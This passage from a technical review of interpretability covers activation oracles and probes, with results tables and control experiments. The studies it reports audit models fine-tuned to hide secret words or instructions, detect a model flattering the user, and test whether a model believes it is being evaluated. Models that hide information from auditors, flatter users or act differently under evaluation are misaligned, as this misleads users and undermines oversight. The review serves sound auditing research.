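If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a stored activation of (0, 20) is scaled to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). A stored activation of (0, 2) gives the same result. This norm matching lets the oracle accept activations from any layer, but it also discards their length, which a linear probe could use. Pan and colleagues replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing h at their chosen layer, activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

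Fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights, using about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the words before or after the stored activations. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and 64,000 are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts.

### The first results

Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested whether oracles could find information that researchers had fine-tuned into a model but that did not appear in the text. In the Taboo task, for example, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle had learned only from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

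| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word (Taboo) | 21% | 4% for the best other interpretability method |
| State a hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best other interpretability method |
| Identify the topic of harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for a method that needs tuning for each task |
| Name facts about invented people (PersonaQA) | about 14% | about 5% for a copy without oracle training |

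The PersonaQA figures are for open-weight models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. On a fourth auditing task, identifying the gender that a model attributes to its user, the oracle was 97% accurate. PersonaQA is not one of the four auditing tasks. On three of those four, oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the target model.

Accuracy depended heavily on which tokens the activations came from. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4% on Taboo with activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% with activations from a single well-chosen token. An auditor looking for an unknown secret couldn't choose that token by checking which one gives the right answer.

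Karvonen and colleagues did not compare their oracles with linear probes. They explain that PersonaQA had too few examples of each attribute, often three to five. That reason doesn't apply to their seven yes/no classification tests, four of which come from the collection Kantamneni and colleagues used to compare probes.

Later comparisons do not favour the oracles. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried to detect when Qwen3-32B had changed its answer to please the user. The oracle's AUC was at most 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe, though they scored the probe on its own training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles trained for a narrow task consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

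Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor result for flattery largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On a similar task, they found an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83, which is a good reason to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of reading the written answer. However, this tendency doesn't explain the flattery result of 0.60, because that figure is already an AUC.

### Where else an answer can come from

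Researchers would learn little about an oracle from a control task with random labels, because the oracle has ample capacity to memorise them. They instead need to rule out particular sources for its answers.

The wording of the question can influence an oracle's answer. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle which number a model was about to output for several arithmetic problems. The correct answers included −8,369, 138 and 2,408, but the oracle kept answering "10" to one wording of the question and usually "12" to another. The most direct control is to ask the same question without activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that in Taboo this prompt would be identical for all 20 secret words, so no method could be right more than one time in 20. They did not run the control, but their inference is sound because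 each word occurs equally often. None of these studies reports a control with random vectors, which would show how injecting any vector at all affects the answer.

The oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Most of its training examples reward this skill. If a model's reasoning mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about it, the oracle may only have recovered the words. Someone with access to the text could then read it instead of using the oracle.

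Taboo and PersonaQA control for text inversion by keeping the answer out of the text. For ordinary reasoning, Jakkli and colleagues compared the oracle with a language model that saw only text. They examined about 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B was about to reconsider its reasoning. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason in about 10% of cases. Removing the cases that the text-only model could also answer left about 5%.

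As a stricter control, Bauer and colleagues trained a model the same way as the oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they ran this control only once, early in the project, and do not consider the result strong evidence.

Another approach keeps the words fixed and changes the text before them. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target model problems with or without essential information, such as the length and width of a pool. They then had it process the same words after each version and gave the oracle the activations at those words. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems and 57% of the incomplete ones, and it gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs.

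Bauer and colleagues include a similar test in their benchmark and report that better training data improved the score. A changed answer shows that the oracle uses the activations, but not that it does more than text inversion, because activations also carry information about earlier words. In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's earlier reasoning in 15 cases. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, each time repeating a keyword from just before the activations.

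The oracle's own knowledge is the third possible source. Jakkli and colleagues studied Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics. Their oracle, a fine-tuned copy of such a model, already had the censored facts and answered as well or better without injected activations. PersonaQA avoids this problem by inventing people and shuffling their attributes, so a name like Ahmed Hassan gives no clue to the person's country or favourite food.

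### Blind spots

An oracle can also fail to report information it has received. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. Training an oracle on the "leaf" model made it worse at finding "leaf".

The effect was clearest for models trained only on the word game and taught to give helpful hints. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The differences between oracles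 were smaller for models that refused to give hints, whose secrets were harder for every oracle to find.

Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations to see where the information was lost. When the target model was giving hints, a probe near the end of the "leaf" oracle identified the hidden word 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the original oracle and 20% for guessing. But when they applied the oracle's final readout to the same layer, the typical rank of "leaf" among all possible tokens was 8,788, compared with 3 in the original oracle. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability.

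The probes may have partly recognised which fine-tuned model the activations came from, since the same models appeared in the training and test data. Bersia and Gaintseva warn of this for their probes on the target models, and it also applies to the probes inside the oracles. Testing on a separately fine-tuned model with the same secret would help check for this. The loss of accuracy in the oracles' answers doesn't depend on these probes.

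Bersia and Gaintseva also injected activations at layer 18 without norm matching, so their result might not have held for the original method. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues used the original training method and found the same pattern in Gemma-2-9B models with secret words and in small OLMo models with a fixation on Italian food or submarines. The Italian-food oracle rarely detected the Italian-food fixation but did detect the submarine fixation.

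Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore a component if it is present in every training activation and no correct answer ever depends on it. The choice of starting model therefore matters for audits. An oracle works best if it learns from a version of the model that lacks the unwanted behaviour, but such a version may not exist if the behaviour arose during pretraining.

### How far to trust a confident answer

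Torrielli and colleagues tested whether oracles give any usable sign that an answer is right. They used Taboo with 20 words, 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle, which makes 6,000 cases for each of four oracles. They compared five measures of confidence, including these three:

- The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 after its answer.
- The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the share of the most common answer is the confidence.
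- The researchers calculate the probability of each of the 20 words and choose the highest.

In the table, AUC measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, 20 options | AUC, written number | AUC, repeated answers | AUC, 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
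| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.887 | 0.959 |

The written confidence score can't be trusted. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of cases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 56 to 78 percentage points for written scores, compared with 6 to 18 for repeated answers and 8 to 13 for the 20 options.

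In almost all of its wrong free answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the 20-option method found the right word, so the activations had influenced the oracle more than its answer showed. But this method requires a list of possible answers, and open questions were supposed to remove that requirement.

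Without a list, agreement among repeated answers is the best guide. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the Taboo answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Agreement doesn't help when an oracle makes the same error consistently, such as always answering "10".

These figures probably make the oracles look better than they are, because Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer for three of the oracles by its accuracy on the same task. For Qwen3.6-27B, the middle layer gave an accuracy of only 6%. Taboo answers are also easy to mark as right or wrong, but in Jakkli and colleagues' tests on reasoning, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were too vague to check, such as the claim that a model was "uncertain about its calculations".

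When a question offers two answers, researchers can compare the answers' probabilities and ask again with the order swapped. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this when it asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being tested or is in real use. Averaging over both orders reduces the effect of any preference for the option listed last.

### What a small probe adds

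An oracle's answer is best treated as a hypothesis about what the activations contain. If the answer is that a model is missing information, for example, researchers can test this by training a linear probe to separate complete from incomplete problems and running the usual controls, which are much easier to interpret for a small probe.

A probe is also useful when the oracle finds nothing. In the test with identical words, the oracle may have failed to detect a sign of missing information, or the activations at those words may not have contained one. Jakkli and colleagues did not train a probe on those activations. A probe that separated the complete problems from the incomplete ones would have shown that the activations contained a sign the oracle failed to detect. If the probe failed too, the sign might be absent or just hard for a linear probe to extract.

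An oracle would be most useful to an auditor looking for an unknown secret, but this is also where it is hardest to combine with a probe, because the auditor has no labelled examples to train one on. The auditor can still ask the oracle the same question about activations from an earlier version of the model. If the oracle gives the same answer for a version that never learned the secret, its answer is not evidence of the secret.

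## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can pass every control for its own learning and still detect something that doesn't affect the model's output, because those controls don't test what the rest of the model does with an activation.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and the rest of the model computes its output as 3x. If y is 1 for past tense and −1 for present tense, a probe on y is always right, even for verbs that weren't in its training data. But changing y never changes the output, so the model doesn't use the tense information that the probe reads.

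### Properties that the training task did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, produced this situation in networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on those pairs from a standard dataset whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained other networks on equally many pairs from the full dataset, then probed all the networks for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

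These are the probe accuracies, in per cent, for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
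| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant in training made almost no difference to the probe's scores. Memorised words don't explain the scores, because the words that revealed the property in the test sentences did not occur in the probe's training data. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, but even networks that started with random vectors encoded some of it. The automatic sorting by tense was only about 89% accurate, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained, but they are unlikely to explain why the scores are so similar.

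In an artificial version, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information but solved the task about equally well, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep irrelevant information.

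### Amnesic probing, step by step

It is harder to find an irrelevant property for a language model, because tense or number may help to predict the next word. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore test for use by removing the property and measuring how the model's predictions change:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on stored activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction. If w is a direction of length 1, replace each activation h with h − (w·h)w. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), this gives (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with w is zero. For a property with several labels, remove one direction per label.
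3. Train a new probe on the result, because other directions may still carry the property. Repeat until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Apply all the removals to the model's activations, let the model finish its computation and measure its predictions.
5. Repeat step 4 with the same number of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT-base, whose activations have 768 dimensions. BERT's task was to predict the word at each position, which it did with about 94% accuracy before any removal, since the word itself was in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

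| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
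| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase far better than guessing, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal.

The evidence that dependency labels matter for word prediction is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. They removed 738 directions, which leaves very little of the activation, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second experiment, BERT had to predict words that were hidden from it. The procedure then removed 820 directions, more than the activation has dimensions, and accuracy fell to 4.7% whether the directions came from the probe or were random.

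The result for phrase boundaries also changed in the second experiment. Removing the directions for phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So a property that seems unused in one setting may have a small effect in another.

The pattern of BERT's mistakes is better evidence than the overall drop, because general damage would be less likely to produce it. With the words hidden, removing the 12-tag version of part of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT also predicted nouns and verbs more often where grammatical words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of such predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

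### When removal deletes the wrong thing

A probe's direction may include other features that correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A small example shows why. Let x be a feature that the model uses for its task and y the feature that carries the property. The probe has four training examples:

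| x | y | Has the property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | 3 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | no |
| 1 | −3 | no |

The sign of y always gives the right answer. But many linear probes, including those that Elazar and colleagues used, are also trained to keep the boundary between the classes far from the nearest examples. The nearest examples are 1 away from the boundary if the probe uses y alone, and 1.41 away if it uses the direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights x and y equally, so training pushes the probe toward that direction.

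Removing it replaces x with (x − y)/2. A model that used only x, and so ignored the property, now receives a value that also depends on y. For an input with x = 1 and y = 3, that value changes from 1 to −1. The model's answers get worse, so amnesic probing would lead to the wrong conclusion that the model had used the property.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem with text classifiers that could not have learned to use a property because it was constant in their training data. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, repeatedly removing the negation property eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two Twitter tasks, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

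Stopping the removal early doesn't necessarily help. On artificial text, a classifier that had ignored sentence length depended on it more after several rounds of removal. Other removal methods can leave the property in place. Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains a classifier together with a probe and tries to make the probe fail. On both Twitter tasks, the resulting classifiers relied on the property about as much as ordinary ones.

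Random directions don't control for this problem, because they are unlikely to remove the correlated features. Elazar and colleagues also ran a more relevant control. After removing the property, they gave BERT the correct labels and retrained its word-prediction layer. For the 12-tag version of part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%. This is consistent with the removal affecting only part of speech, but correct labels also help when nothing is missing, so they may have made up for the loss of other information.

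Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a model known not to use the property, since removal should leave that model's behaviour unchanged. This is practical for a small classifier, but it is hard to train a large language model that is certain not to use part of speech.

### Editing a few neurons or one part of a structure

A sparse probe makes the intervention simpler. Researchers can set the selected neurons to zero, or to their average values, and compare the effect with that of doing the same to other neurons from the same layers. The comparison neurons should be about as active as the selected ones, since switching off neurons that are nearly always zero would change very little. Editing a few neurons is less likely to damage the whole activation than removing hundreds of directions. But duplicates, such as those Cavus and colleagues found for most of their hallucination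 neurons, are a bigger problem, so if switching off a few neurons has no effect, it makes sense to try larger groups.

A structured probe allows a more specific test, in which researchers edit one part of the structure and predict which part of the output should change. For "the actor will see the chef", they could change the subject in the structure from "actor" to "linguist", then ask the model who sees someone and whom they see. If the model uses the structure as the probe describes it, the first answer should become "linguist" and the second should remain "chef". If both answers change, the edit has probably altered more than the subject.

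A disturbance is much more likely to cause a general fall in accuracy than to produce this pattern. The Othello interventions passed a test of this kind, since the predicted moves matched the edited board. The causal test on reasoning graphs is less specific because it moves the whole graph towards the correct one and measures only the final answers.

### Rhymes at the end of a line

A model completing a couplet that begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright," has to end the second line with a rhyme, on average about eight tokens later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models already represent the rhyme at the line break and whether they use that representation to produce it.

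One study trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word the model would later use as its rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the positions after it. For Gemma 3, the largest gap between the line break and the next position rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

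Ma and Rui then replaced activations with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They counted how often the completed second line rhymed with the new word. These are the results when they replaced the activations of every layer at one position:

| Model | Replaced at the line break | Replaced at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
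| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Replacing its line-break activation at layer 33 alone redirected 63% of the rhymes, while the last word of the first line lost most of its influence around layer 30. The other models seemed to attend to that word while generating the second line. The rhyme information that the probe found at their line breaks may have been a by-product of this attention.

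The lack of an effect in Qwen and Llama is fairly convincing, because the same edit worked at the last word in both models and at the line break in Gemma. Adding an average difference between rhyme sounds to the activations, instead of replacing them, gave the same pattern with far more data. But the replacement experiment used only five pairs of words, and couplets are a narrow test of planning.

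Ma and Rui also looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that bring the rhyme to the line break. They replaced the outputs of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. No single head had a measurable effect, and the three heads that attended most to the last word had almost no effect together. Replacing five heads together redirected 46% of the rhymes, an effect that testing heads one at a time would have missed. In a stricter test that changed only what the heads received from the last word, the five heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, while random sets of heads had no effect.

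### Hidden grids and worked examples

In another task, a model reads a list of fruits visited on a random walk across a hidden grid, so neighbours in the list are also neighbours on the grid. It then sees examples of moving two steps in one direction, such as from lime to cucumber, and has to make the same move from a new fruit. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found that nine models did better when the prompt began with solved examples from other grids, where the fruits were arranged differently.

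The researchers trained a structured probe to predict which fruits are neighbours. It uses the same kind of squared distance as the structural probe for syntax, with a learned matrix W:

probability of being neighbours = 1 / (1 + exp(‖Wᵀ(h_u − h_v)‖² − β))

where β is a learned threshold. For most of the grids, W reduces each activation to two coordinates, which amounts to placing the fruits on a map. The probe recovered the neighbours about equally well with anywhere from 0 to 32 solved examples, so a clearer map does not explain the better answers.

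Matsutani and colleagues then erased the probe's directions from the activations at the fruits in the list, retraining the probe and repeating the erasure as in amnesic probing. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions and changed each activation by the same amount. Erasing the probe's directions lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger with solved examples. They conclude that the examples produce "greater, though still partial" use of the map the probe reads. The result does not show that models start using the map only after seeing examples.

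Part of the difference may arise because the models do badly without solved examples. If a model gives the correct answer little more probability than chance, erasing the map can't lower that probability much. The researchers divided each drop by the original probability, but this doesn't remove the limit. Erasing random directions also controls only for general damage, and erasing the map may remove related information, such as which fruits were next to each other in the list.

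The experiment also shows how a researcher could miss a property that a model uses. The directions that carried the map changed as the number of solved examples in the prompt increased, and probes trained on prompts with examples did poorly on prompts without them. Erasing the directions found with one kind of prompt might therefore leave much of the map intact with another.

### Disturbances that a model may not report

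Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe's answers with the model's. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations at every word of one sentence, without changing the text. The model then had to name the altered sentence, which it would get right 11.1% of the time by guessing. A linear probe predicted which sentence was altered from the activation at the position where the model answers.

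| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

These results are for a vector four times as long as a typical activation, added at the first layer. When the researchers added it at layer 6 instead, the released model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time. How accurately the model reports a disturbance therefore depends heavily on the layer where it occurs.

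The early gap resembles the one in the Pythia readout study, where information was decodable before the models' answers reflected it. But the comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials in each round of testing, while the model answered without examples. So early in its training, the model might also have failed to understand the question. Asking it a simpler question, such as which sentence mentions a dog, would help separate this problem from a failure to report disturbances.

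Much of the probe's success also doesn't require a trained model. Before the model had any training, the probe was 37.2% accurate, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. In three other untrained networks, with a stronger disturbance and no question in the prompt, a probe reading a token 256 tokens after the list still identified the altered sentence 21.5% of the time. Random weights can evidently carry a trace of the disturbance to later tokens.

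The text gives no clue to which sentence was disturbed, so the released model's correct answers must depend on some effect of the disturbance. As Rubin and colleagues acknowledge, this may not be the effect the probe detects. Removing the probe's directions just before the model answers would test whether it is. Without that experiment, the results show that the model can often report an artificial disturbance, but not that it can report on its own reasoning in general.

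### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds, without any intervention | The property is decodable | The model ignores it |
| Removal does more damage than random removal | The model uses something in the removed directions | It uses a correlated property |
| Editing one part changes only the matching output | The edited information can control that output | The model normally relies on another source |
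| Removal or editing has no effect | There is no evidence of use under these conditions | The model uses a copy, or restores what the edit removed |

If removing a property has no effect on a model's behavior, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, partly because later layers can restore it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The words were not masked in this experiment, so BERT could recompute their parts of speech.

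Amnesic probing may also miss a property that the model stores nonlinearly. The method stops when a linear probe fails, so it would remove nothing if the property were a product of two other features, as the colour of an Othello disc can be. Later layers could still calculate the property from those two features.

An edit can also be too weak, so researchers should check that an equally strong edit made somewhere else changes the output, as Ma and Rui did at the last word. Finally, the chosen output may not depend on the property. Elazar and colleagues measured only word prediction, so their results don't show whether BERT would need phrase boundaries for another task, such as answering questions about a text.
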